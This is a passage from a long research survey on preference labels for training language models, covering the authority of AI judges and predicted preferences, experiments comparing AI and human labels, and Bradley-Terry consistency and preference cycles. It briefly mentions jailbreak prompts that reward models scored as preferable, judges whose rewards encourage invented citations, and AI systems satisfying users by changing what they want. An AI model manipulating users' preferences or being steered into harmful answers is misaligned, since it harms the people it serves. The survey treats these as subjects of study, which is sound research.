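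Principles can also conflict. Huang and colleagues included each one independently and left the trade-offs to the model. The participants endorsed a list of principles but never decided what should happen when two of them conflict, which is when an assistant most needs guidance.

### Whether a prediction can carry authority

A developer could skip the principles and predict people's choices directly. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses data from an online experiment in Brazil to test whether "digital twins", language models personalized to individual citizens, can predict those citizens' views on policy proposals they haven't evaluated. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025) proposes training AI proxies on individual shareholders' preferences and letting them vote. Jury learning, one of Coyne's examples of the authority role, also relies on prediction.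 It models every labeller in a dataset and lets a developer choose which people or groups determine the result, and in what proportion.

An accurate prediction is good evidence of what people would choose, but it is unclear why it should have the authority of their actual choice. An exit poll can call an election correctly, yet the winner takes office because of the votes. Voters can also change their minds or surprise the pollsters, and a system that acts on predictions takes that power away from them. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) argues against automating the parts of democracy that are valuable in themselves. On that view, replacing a vote with a prediction loses something even when the prediction is correct.

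Medical ethicists have a similar dispute about patients who can no longer decide for themselves. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* describes one way of respecting such patients as making the choice they would have made. Critics reply that how the choice is reached also matters. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* makes a categorical distinction between a predicted preference and one that a patient has formed, reflected on and explicitly authorized for later use. The case for prediction is arguably stronger in medicine than in AI training, because nobody can ask an unconscious patient, while a developer can ask at least a sample of the public, though not about hundreds of thousands of pairs.

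Defenders of machine judges reasonably reply that people can delegate decisions. Coyne points out that governments hand some of their authority to independent agencies. Similarly, a public could endorse a set of principles and authorize a judge to apply them. The judge's authority would then come from its appointment, so it wouldn't need to predict how anyone would vote. This seems right in principle, but the appointment can cover only what people knowingly agreed to, and they would need a way to inspect the judge's decisions and withdraw their consent.

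Existing projects don't go this far. The participants in the collective constitution knew their statements would become rules for training a chatbot, but endorsing a rule is different from approving a particular judge's use of it. In OpenAI's project, about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked answers to sensitive prompts. Researchers and a reasoning model turned the rankings into proposed changes to the Model Spec. The company adopted some and set others aside, and it didn't check the final proposals with the participants. OpenAI acknowledges that a process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

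The Model Spec ranker's labels matched the participants' about 80% of the time, but even perfect agreement wouldn't have given the ranker the participants' authority. The participants' role was closer to providing evidence than exercising authority, since OpenAI kept the final decision.

### Whether preferences are the right target

Even preferences from a legitimate source may be the wrong thing to train on. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that preferences are an incomplete guide to what people value. A preference records which option someone favored but not why. One person might pick the moon-landing explanation because it is honest and another because it is detailed. They give the same label, but they would disagree about an answer that was detailed and false.

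People construct preferences from their reasons and values, but sometimes these don't determine which option they prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a materially secure one without political freedoms. This person may prefer neither option, yet not consider them equally good. Preferences also change over time, and people may adapt them to oppressive circumstances.

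Developers who collect preferences can also ask the wrong question. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that generates copyrighted stories, most might say yes. Their answers are useful for learning what they enjoy, but don't show that the model should generate these stories, because the users weren't asked to consider the copyright holders.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose training each system to meet standards that suit its role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should help someone think through a hard choice without pretending to know the best option, and may refuse to help them harm others. They argue that RLHF often works this way already. Labellers apply a standard when they pick the more helpful or less harmful answer, and a model can learn that standard from their labels.

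On this account, a machine label has to apply the standard correctly, but it doesn't have to match anyone's personal preference. This makes AI judges with written principles look more attractive, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count Constitutional AI and its collective version as steps in the right direction. But they note that, without a formal theory of how to reason about such standards, the only general check on a judge is to compare it with fallible human judgments. Where people haven't reached an agreement, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using norms that people *would* agree to. This brings back the problem of prediction, since people haven't actually made the predicted agreement.

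The case for using preferences as evidence is still good, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of it. In narrow tasks such as planning a trip, people can usually weigh cost against comfort, and a single reward may describe their choices well enough. Lambert adds that people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

Comparisons also help clarify what a written standard means. OpenAI gives the example of a rule that its model "should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum". Readers who interpret this rule differently could rank the same answers differently. Asking people to rank actual answers shows what they think the rule requires.

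Much of the more recent work extends the criticism. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers and found that most never defined values and relied heavily on preferences instead. They worry that replacing human labellers with AI judges will remove ways for people to contest the values in a model. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly by interacting with AI, so a system could satisfy its users by changing what they want.

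*Position* (2026) goes further and argues against training on aggregated human preferences even when they are coherent, because they often lead societies into dysfunction. That may be true, but it makes the question of authority harder, because someone has to decide which preferences to disregard, and people may reasonably object if the developer decides for them.

Coyne's framework suggests a partial defence of preferences. A community's attitudes help determine what counts as offensive there, so preferences are the right thing to measure when judging offensiveness. For a medication dosage, preferences are at most a clue to the right answer. Coyne therefore recommends collecting labels for each quality separately and giving them a role that suits it. Developers would still have to decide how much weight each quality gets, and whether to settle that by their own judgment, by evidence or by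 asking the public.

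## How machine labels compare with human labels in experiments

Counting how often machine and human labels match takes much less compute than training a policy on each set of labels and comparing the policies, but the match rate is often a poor predictor of which policy will be better.

### A scripted teacher against a crowd

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran both tests on a simulated two-legged robot. Its three tasks were standing, walking and running, each with a hand-written reward function. The scripted teacher was an error-free oracle like the one in B-Pref. The human labels came from 2,033 people in 46 countries, who read a description of the task and watched two clips side by side. They could choose either clip, call the two equal, or say they couldn't tell. Fifty people judged each pair,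 and the majority answer became the label.

Metcalf and colleagues trained each policy for 500,000 steps and repeated the training with ten random seeds. During the first 190,000 steps, the reward model received 1,000 labelled pairs in ten rounds of 100. They scored each policy by dividing the reward it earned by the reward that a reference policy, trained directly on the task's reward function, earned at the same point in training. A score of 1 means that the policy trained from labels earned as much reward as the reference policy.

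| Task | Matching labels in the first round | Score after the first round (human / scripted labels) | Average score after the last round (human / scripted labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

The first round gives the cleanest comparison because both labellers saw the same clips. The robot had not yet learned anything about its task, so its movements were mostly unstructured. Human labels produced the better policy on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that this is because people often declared a tie, while the oracle never did. When neither clip shows any useful movement, the oracle still picks one because of a small difference in reward, and the reward model has to fit that label. This explanation is consistent with the success of the B-Pref teacher that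 could give ties.

Metcalf and colleagues also conclude that labels don't need to match closely for the policies to perform alike. They cite running, which had the fewest matching labels and the smallest difference in score. This is weak evidence, because running is the hardest of the three tasks and the reference policy had probably barely begun to learn it after so little training. If so, almost any policy would have scored close to 1.

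Up to the last round of labels, the two kinds of policy performed about equally well. On the standing task, for instance, they averaged 0.59 and 0.60. After that, each policy depended on what its reward model had already learned, and the reward models trained on scripted labels gave better results on every task. Metcalf and colleagues think that people are less able to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target.

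The same reward function produced the scripted labels and scored every policy. If people and the formula disagree about what good standing looks like, a policy that does exactly what people want will lose points. Policies trained on human labels may therefore score lower because the labels are poor, or because they describe a slightly different task.

Some of the results favour the second explanation. People agreed with each other more as training went on. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for complete agreement, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. By the eighth round, people agreed strongly on most of the standing pairs. Yet over the ten rounds, their labels matched the oracle's least on standing, which also had by far the largest gap in the final scores. If people couldn't tell the clips apart, they would have disagreed with one another as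 well. They seem instead to have shared an idea of good standing that the formula doesn't capture.

The score on the walking task is a poor guide to how the robot moves. In the example that Metcalf and colleagues print, the "walk" learned from people is a run, because both of the robot's feet leave the ground. Policies trained on human labels for walking still averaged 0.80, so the formula apparently gives a running robot most of the marks for walking. A new group of people could have compared the finished policies, but all the published scores come from the formula.

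Keeping only the pairs on which people agreed most did not consistently improve results when Metcalf and colleagues tried it with the first round of labels. On walking, the 100 pairs with the most agreement gave a score of 0.56, compared with 0.87 for 100 pairs chosen at random. They also did worse than random pairs on standing, and only slightly better on running. One possible reason is that clear-cut pairs tend to resemble each other, so the reward model is trained on less variety. The pairs with the least agreement did worst on every task.

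Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decomposition and Foresight* that unsolved real-world problems have no scripted teacher. In a study of 18 users, they compared how human and simulated teachers choose and how the resulting agents behave. Each user took part in only one condition (a between-subjects design), which left so few people in each that the study could detect only large differences.

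### AI judges against human labellers

AI judges are usually evaluated against human labels. In a 2023 comparison of AI and human feedback, Lee and colleagues found that their best judge, the largest version of Google's PaLM 2 model, agreed with human choices between summaries 78% of the time. People labelling the same dataset agreed with one another 73 to 77% of the time, so the judge appeared to agree with people about as often as they agree with each other.

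That comparison favours the judge, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been highly confident, and those are presumably easier. A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other, just by consistently picking the majority's choice. Suppose that 73 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, as in the moon-landing example. Two people drawn at random will make the same choice only 61% of the time ($0.73^2 + 0.27^2$). A judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 73% of the time, which is 12 points higher.

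On other tasks, the judge did less well. Its best prompts reached 69% agreement on helpfulness and 72% on harmlessness.

Policies trained on AI labels were about as good as those trained on human labels. Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the model it started from 71% of the time on summaries, compared with 73% for the policy trained on human labels. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Part of the improvement on summaries came from length, since both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length reduced the summary figures to 59% and 61%. Evaluators rated 88% of answers from the policy trained on AI labels as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the starting model.

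The harmlessness result is striking because the reward model trained on AI labels produced the safer policy, even though it was less accurate at predicting held-out human choices. It predicted them correctly 70% of the time, compared with 72% for the reward model trained on human labels.

Lee and colleagues also tried a much worse judge, the smallest PaLM 2. It agreed with people on only 63% of the pairs of summaries, and in 56% of cases it chose the same position after the two summaries were swapped. Evaluators still preferred the policy trained with its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, which is not significantly different from the 71% for the policy trained with the large judge's labels.

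In their one direct test of label accuracy, Lee and colleagues trained two policies on labels from the same large judge, using prompts that gave 76% and 78% agreement with people. As expected, evaluators preferred the policy trained on the more accurate labels, choosing it 59% of the time. But the reward model fitted to those labels was less accurate than the other, at 74% compared with 78%. They acknowledge that two policies are too few to establish a pattern.

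Agreement can also be far lower. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the method of prompting for a good and a bad answer, also trained reward models on the labels of AI judges. They tested the reward models on 2,000 pairs that people had labelled. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, the reward model picked people's choice on harmlessness only 35.6% of the time. Over 2,000 pairs, that is too far below 50% to be bad luck, so the reward model had learned something systematically opposed to the human labels. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the figure was 45.7%, still below chance. On helpfulness, the two reward models picked people's choice 61% and 66% of the time.

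These figures are for reward models trained on the judges' labels, so the judges themselves may have been somewhat better or worse. The judges were also given no worked examples, though Bai and colleagues had found that a judge of harmlessness needs both examples and well over 10 billion parameters to beat chance. The human labels may be partly at fault too, since they came from the same company whose crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers. The policy trained with the 30-billion-parameter judge still avoided harmful answers reasonably well, while the one trained with the 7-billion-parameter judge did poorly.

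### Simulating the variety of a crowd

A machine judge can match people's choices on average and still behave very differently from a group of human labellers. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) encountered this problem in *AlpacaFarm* when they built a simulator for developing training methods without paying human labellers. They needed machine labels that would reproduce the effects of training a model on human labels, including the failures.

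The experiment began with a single GPT-4 prompt, which agreed with the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time. Another crowdworker agreed with that majority 66% of the time. But GPT-4's labels were far more consistent than human labels. A new human label differed from the majority of three others 35% of the time, while a new GPT-4 label differed from GPT-4's own majority only 10% of the time.

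This changed the course of training. When policies were trained on human labels, people at first liked them more as the learned reward rose, then began to like them less. When GPT-4 provided both the labels and the evaluations, this decline never appeared. A researcher relying on this simulation would have concluded that training could safely continue for much longer. In this simulation, generating 1,024 answers and keeping the one with the highest learned reward also looked much better than reinforcement learning, although human labels had shown the opposite.

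Dubois and colleagues then added variability by creating 13 simulated labellers from different models and prompts and flipping a quarter of the labels at random. This reproduced the rise and fall seen with people. Random flips alone seemed to produce some decline, but the effect was strongest with both changes. The simulated labellers also ranked the methods and models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

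The realistic labels were bad for training an actual product, however. Dubois and colleagues asked people to compare several policies with Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time:

| Source of the training labels | How often people preferred the policy to Davinci003 |
|---|---|
| Human labellers | 55% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| Simulated crowd | 43% |

Training on the machine labels that best imitated a crowd did not improve the policy. A researcher who wants to know how a method will behave with human labels needs the noise in these labels, but the noise is only harmful to a developer who wants a good policy. Whether machine labels are a good substitute for human labels therefore depends on which of these purposes they are meant to serve.

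### Gains that come from a stronger model

Most of the results above compare a trained policy with its starting model, which may be weaker than it needs to be. Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, noticed that popular open recipes first trained a model to imitate answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preference labels from GPT-4. Any improvement in the second stage might just come from the switch to GPT-4.

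To test this, they had GPT-4 write the answers for imitation as well. When the models had first imitated GPT-3.5, AI feedback raised most of their win rates by more than ten percentage points. But imitating GPT-4 alone did as well as the two-stage recipe or better for every base model they tried. When GPT-4 both wrote the answers and judged the pairs, the preference labels added little or nothing. The results with Claude followed the same pattern. GPT-4 or Claude also graded the finished models with the same prompt used to produce the labels, which should have favoured the policies trained on those labels.

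One explanation is that a judge can only choose among the answers it is given. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem that has 100 possible answers. A strong teacher's answers rank around the 80th percentile and a weak student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher brings the student directly to the teacher's level. Picking the better of two student answers also improves the student, but few of the pairs contain an answer as good as the teacher's typical one.

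They don't extend this conclusion to human feedback. People find it much easier to choose between two long answers than to write one, so their demonstrations are often worse than the answers they would prefer. For a language model, writing an answer may be easier than comparing two.

A stronger judge can't fully explain the gains from AI feedback. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, a model scored answers from a policy that began as an exact copy of it. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's 66% of the time, with no stronger model involved. Geng and colleagues' size-rule experiments also improved a model using answers from models no stronger than it. However, Sharma and colleagues have shown that many published gains are overstated, and a fair test should compare AI feedback with training a model to imitate the judge's own answers.

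### Measurements with newer judges

Judges have improved a great deal since PaLM 2, but their measured agreement with people hasn't risen much. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), three experts judged each of 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking matched the experts' majority preference 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%. Comparing two research assistants' outputs is harder than choosing between summaries of Reddit posts, so judges may have become better at matching people despite the similar figures. With 100 samples, differences of a few points could also be due to chance.

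The study also reports Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance, given how often each picks each option:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost identical raw agreement with the experts, but after correcting for chance, they scored 0.44 and 0.27. These scores imply that chance alone would have produced about 56% agreement for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Chance agreement is high when one option wins most of the time, because a judge that usually picks that option will often match the experts even if it can't tell which cases are exceptions. A majority vote among three AI judges lowered agreement to 69%.

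The judges also erred toward strictness. When experts found that an answer failed a criterion, the judges agreed 89 to 98% of the time, but they marked criteria as met less often than the experts did. Partly met criteria probably account for much of the difference.

Smaller open models still do badly on some human labels. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (Galatolo and Beloucif, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters as judges on three datasets. The largest matched 90% of the labels in one dataset and 71% in another, both labelled by GPT-4. On the third, which records human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness, it matched 47%, and none of the five did meaningfully better than chance.

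Human labellers agree with one another on only about 63% of such pairs, so no judge could have scored very high. But a simple classifier trained on 500 of the human labels reached 57 to 62%, so the labels contained a learnable pattern. PaLM 2 had also reached about 70% on data from the same collection. Size and prompting probably explain some of the difference. A developer who had checked the 14-billion-parameter judge only against GPT-4's labels would have badly misjudged how well it predicts people's choices.

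### Why agreement doesn't predict the policy

Two studies from 2026 set out to measure the gap between a judge's accuracy and its usefulness in training. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a large reference judge to predict which of two short stories from Reddit had received more votes. It was right on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges to reproduce its choices. Some answered immediately, and others reasoned first.

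The reasoning judges were more accurate than the immediate judges at every size. But when each judge labelled pairs of new stories during a policy's training, the immediate judges produced the better policy in seven of eight matched comparisons, as rated by the reference judge. In one experiment with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the policy trained with the immediate judge peaked at an Elo rating of 961. The policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below a policy whose reasoning judge had received no special training. Less accurate versions of the reasoning judge, saved partway through its training, sometimes produced better policies than the final version.

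The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not have caused the worse results. The reference judge was an immediate judge trained by the same method as the better-performing judges, which may have given it some of the same weaknesses. A smaller follow-up with a different reference judge was inconclusive.

One likely reason for the gap is that accuracy tests and training use different pairs. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that benchmarks contain a fixed set of answers, while training applies the reward only to what the current policy writes, so the measured accuracy may mislead when these answers differ substantially. In Raychev and colleagues' experiment, the accuracy test used stories written by people, and the policy's stories moved further from its starting point with every update.

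The agreement rate also doesn't show which pairs a judge gets wrong. Two judges might each agree with people on 90% of pairs. If the first makes its mistakes at random, the better answer still wins nine times out of ten across many similar pairs, and the reward model learns the right order. The second might be wrong only when an answer contains an invented citation, because it always prefers that answer. Its reward model learns that invented citations are good, and training then makes them more common.

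A judge can be mostly right and still give the policy little to learn from. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), judges checked answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, either with a true-or-false verdict on each criterion or with a rating from 0 to 10. The policy writes eight answers to each question and learns from the differences in their scores. If six answers score 0.8, one scores 0.6 and one scores 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, and the policy learns nothing about which of the six is best.

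Ratings produced fewer ties than true-or-false verdicts. With the stronger of two judges, they were less accurate in all four settings, yet they gave better policies in seven of eight comparisons. Most improvements were small, and the largest was from 0.557 to 0.589 on a scientific benchmark. Other language models supplied both the correct verdicts and the final scores, so this experiment doesn't show which policies people would have preferred.

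How much accuracy matters also depends on what the reward is used for. Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, strongly predict how well a reward model will pick the best of several finished answers, a task close to what the benchmark measures. When reward models were used to train a policy, results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy descended from the same base model, which label agreement does not measure.

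Human labels depend on how researchers ask for them. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) compared two ways of collecting labels: rating each answer separately and choosing between two answers. The ratings contradicted the choices in 60% of comparisons, for both people and AI judges. An AI judge could therefore agree well with people's choices but poorly with their ratings of the same answers.

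## Whether one hidden reward can lie behind a set of preferences

A hidden reward gives each answer a single number, and some sets of preference labels couldn't have come from any such numbers. Requiring the numbers to match how often a judge picks one answer over another rules out more sets than requiring them only to put the answers in order. The Bradley-Terry model is stricter still, because it fixes the exact formula relating the numbers to how often the judge picks each answer.

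### From a ranking to a reward

If a judge always gives the same answer to the same question, its choices follow a ranking when they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the judge either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. With a finite number of options, these two properties are enough to list the options from best to worst and assign them rewards in that order. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 work as well as 100, 1 and 0, because the choices don't show how much better one option is than another.

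The usual violation is a cycle, in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. No reward fits, since A would need a higher reward than itself. A cycle takes at least three options, so datasets with one pair of answers per prompt, such as those Geng and colleagues made with the size rule, can't contain one. We therefore can't use them to check directly whether the labeller was consistent.

Most labellers also give different answers to the same question at different times. Suppose that a judge has a score for each option and picks the higher-scoring one more often the wider the gap. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap between A and C is at least as wide as either of the others. The judge should then pick A over C at least as often as it picks A over B or B over C:

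$$P(A \succ C) \geq \max\big[P(A \succ B),\, P(B \succ C)\big]$$

whenever both probabilities on the right are at least one half. This condition is called strong stochastic transitivity. It holds for any curve that turns wider gaps into higher probabilities. It also holds if the judge adds independent random noise to each score, provided that the noise has the same distribution for every option.

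In the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between two options equals the log-odds of choosing one over the other, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the two choice probabilities. Because reward gaps add up along a chain of comparisons, log-odds must too. If A beats B and B beats C, each 73% of the time, then A must beat C 88% of the time. If A beat C only 80% of the time, the preferences would still satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, but no Bradley-Terry reward could produce all three preferences.

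In the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a judge prefers one answer to another equal the difference in their rewards, so log-odds must sum to zero around any closed loop. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. Every step has log-odds of $\log 2$, so the loop sums to $3 \log 2$, or about 2.1. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, so a developer who saw only the fitted rewards would conclude that the judge was indifferent.

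### Labels that come from a known rule

Scripted teachers compare total rewards, which are numbers, so their strict preferences can't form a cycle unless they make random errors. With the right settings, B-Pref's random teacher follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly.

Other scripted teachers break one of the conditions while still following a reward. The mistaken teacher picks the better segment 90% of the time, however large the gap. If A is better than B and B is better than C, it therefore picks A over C 90% of the time, but under the Bradley-Terry model A should beat C 99% of the time. The tie-giving teacher can also be inconsistent. If A, B and C have total rewards of 5, 4.4 and 3.8 and the tie threshold is 1, it calls A and B equal and B and C equal, yet prefers A to C. An algorithm that does well with these teachers has recovered a reward that somebody wrote, so its success is no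 evidence that a reward lies behind the choices of a person or an AI judge.

It is harder to predict whether a single hidden reward can explain constructed preferences. Labels from two fixed sources fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, as shown earlier, although nobody preferred anything. With more sources, the labels may not fit. Kim and colleagues ranked five model setups and labelled each answer by the setup it came from. Suppose that, for some prompt, answer A comes only from the middle setup, answer B comes from the best setup 38% of the time and the second-worst 62% of the time, and answer C comes from the second-best setup 62% of the time and the worst 38% of the time. The labels then favour A over B, B over C and C over A, each about 62% of the time. These percentages are contrived, but the example shows that a strict ranking of sources doesn't guarantee a consistent ranking of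 answers.

### Coherent judgments that don't add up

A judge can also follow a sensible ranking every time and still produce labels that no single reward explains. In Constitutional AI, the program draws a principle at random for each comparison. Suppose the judge ranks three answers A, B, C for 60% of the draws and B, C, A for the other 40%. A then wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the other two answers, and B always beats C.

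These labels contain no majority cycle, but they violate strong stochastic transitivity. Since B beats C every time, A should beat C every time too. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to equal numbers of labels on each pair gives B a reward of about 1.55, A 1.24 and C 0. The fitted reward puts B first and gets every pair wrong:

| Comparison | Share of labels | Bradley-Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
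| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fit does reproduce each answer's average win rate, which is 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. The loss is lowest when every answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An answer with a higher reward also has a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards must rank the answers by average win rate. The Borda count, a voting rule, ranks options in the same way.

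Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that this happens whenever every pair is equally likely to be compared and labels depend on hidden context. They use that term for anything that affects the choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the principle drawn, the labeller's identity, the labelling instructions or a passing mood.

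The Borda count makes the order of A and B depend on C. Without C, A would come first, with 60% of the labels. The order also depends on how many labels the developer collects on each pair. If the developer collects more than twice as many on A and B as on each of the other pairs, the fit puts A first again. It would be odd for a reward that existed before the labels to change with the set of options or the mix of comparisons.

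It also gives labellers a reason to misreport their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If everyone who ranks A first pretended to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 70% to 40%. A would keep its 60% and come first.

B may still be the right winner, however, because the labels don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose that the 60% value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A is then worth 6 on average and B only 1.4. Suppose instead that the 60% value A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, while the 40% value B at 10, C at 1 and A at 0. B is then worth 4.6 on average and A only 1.2. Both cases produce the same labels, so no algorithm could tell them apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons can't in general reveal the average value of each option. Comparisons do give the right order in the special case where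 the hidden context adds the same kind of independent, well-behaved noise to every option.

One example is a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps the majority slightly but greatly harms the poorer students.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) describes an alternative to assuming a single reward. Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers no rival policy beats more than half the time. In the example with two rankings, that policy always gives answer A. With a symmetric three-way cycle, it gives each answer a third of the time.

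### A real dataset with two objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic. People chose the more helpful and honest answer in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. When a reward model is trained on both halves together, its input doesn't include which criterion the labeller used.

A reward model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher than the safe one for 52% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness labels did so for 4%, but it was no better than chance at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts. A model trained on both sets of labels scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks. Its reward is a compromise between helpfulness and harmlessness, so a very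 helpful answer can outscore a safe one despite being harmful.

The reward model in Constitutional AI combined the same two objectives, and its hidden context also included whether a person or a machine had made the choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a range of possible rewards for each answer, so that an answer with a high reward under one objective and a low reward under the other gets a wide range. They estimated how much of the variation in reward the answers themselves explained. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. The method thus detected the mixture without using information about which labels were which. In another version, judging answers by the low end of their range reduced the jailbreak figure to 13%, compared with 25% for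 the ordinary reward model, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68%.

A more powerful reward model won't necessarily fit the preferences better. Dong and colleagues point out that a model has to distinguish answers before it can rank them. If a crude model treats two of the three answers in a cycle as identical, it misses a real difference between them but never has to rank them. A more detailed model can distinguish all three, but no reward can fit the full cycle. They tested this on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the representation became more detailed, the loss from ignoring differences fell and the loss from inconsistent preferences rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

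### How consistent people are

If people's preferences were also circular (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A), inconsistent AI judges would be no worse than people as a source of labels. Research on this goes back at least to 1969, when the psychologist Amos Tversky reported intransitive judgments. Ford, Bahk and colleagues review the literature in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) and write that violations of transitivity mostly involve options of nearly equal value. They also cite Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), who found that serious violations are rare after accounting for random variation in people's answers.

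This work supports treating one person's choices as a noisy ranking. It is weaker evidence about preference datasets, which usually pool many people's choices. Three people who rank the answers A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B are each consistent. But as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two to one, which is the same cycle as in Dong and colleagues' example.

Crowds seem to hold several rankings at once. In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a runaway car should hit. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, fitted three rankings to these choices. The largest accounted for 59% of comparisons and favoured sparing children and pregnant women. The second accounted for 26% and placed doctors and executives above children and pregnant women. The third accounted for the remaining 15%.

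### Cycles in AI judgments

AI judges sometimes produce cycles, and how often depends on the judge and on how similar the answers are. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two OpenAI models compare answers from three chatbots at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's choices were intransitive on 4% of prompts when the chatbots differed clearly in ability, and on 8% when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's choices were intransitive on 21 to 23% of prompts, regardless of which chatbots it compared. Flipping a coin for each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was only slightly more consistent than chance.

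Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the prompts left no cycles in a comparison of 20 chatbots, which is reassuring for someone who wants to rank chatbots. But a reward model has to score individual answers to individual prompts, where the cycles remain.

In a larger study, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 13 models judge six answers to each of 650 questions. Each model compared every pair of answers in both orders, for 30 judgments per question. The researchers then counted the fewest judgments that would have to change to leave a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. When the answers came from six models of very different ability, this number ranged from 1.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 4.4 for Claude 3 Haiku. When a single model had written all six, it ranged from 4.1 to 8.9. This harder test is closer to reward-model training,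 where the current policy often writes both answers.

Most of these changes are needed because the judge gave conflicting verdicts on the same two answers, and few are due to cycles. On the harder questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts were inconsistent on 25% of pairs when the order was reversed. That is 3.75 of the 15 pairs, and each requires at least one change, leaving only about 0.3 of the 4.1 changes to explain. Averaging over both orders, as Lee, Phatale and colleagues did, would turn many of these conflicts into near-ties.

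Some of the inconsistency may come from criteria that change between comparisons, which is another form of hidden context. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair, the number of changes needed fell by 11%.

Twenty graduate students also judged 50 of the questions. Their judgments needed 2.2 changes on the easier sets and 6.5 on the harder ones, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro's in both cases. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so the human figures include disagreement between people, while the model figures compare each model only with itself. The human figures describe a pooled dataset fairly well but give little evidence about whether any one student was inconsistent.

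In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had three small models compare candidates for scarce resources, namely households applying for housing assistance and patients in an emergency department. The share of cyclic triples stayed about the same as the lists grew. The researchers contrast this with a Bradley-Terry model with equally spaced scores, where cycles become rarer as the list grows, because most people on a long list have very different scores.

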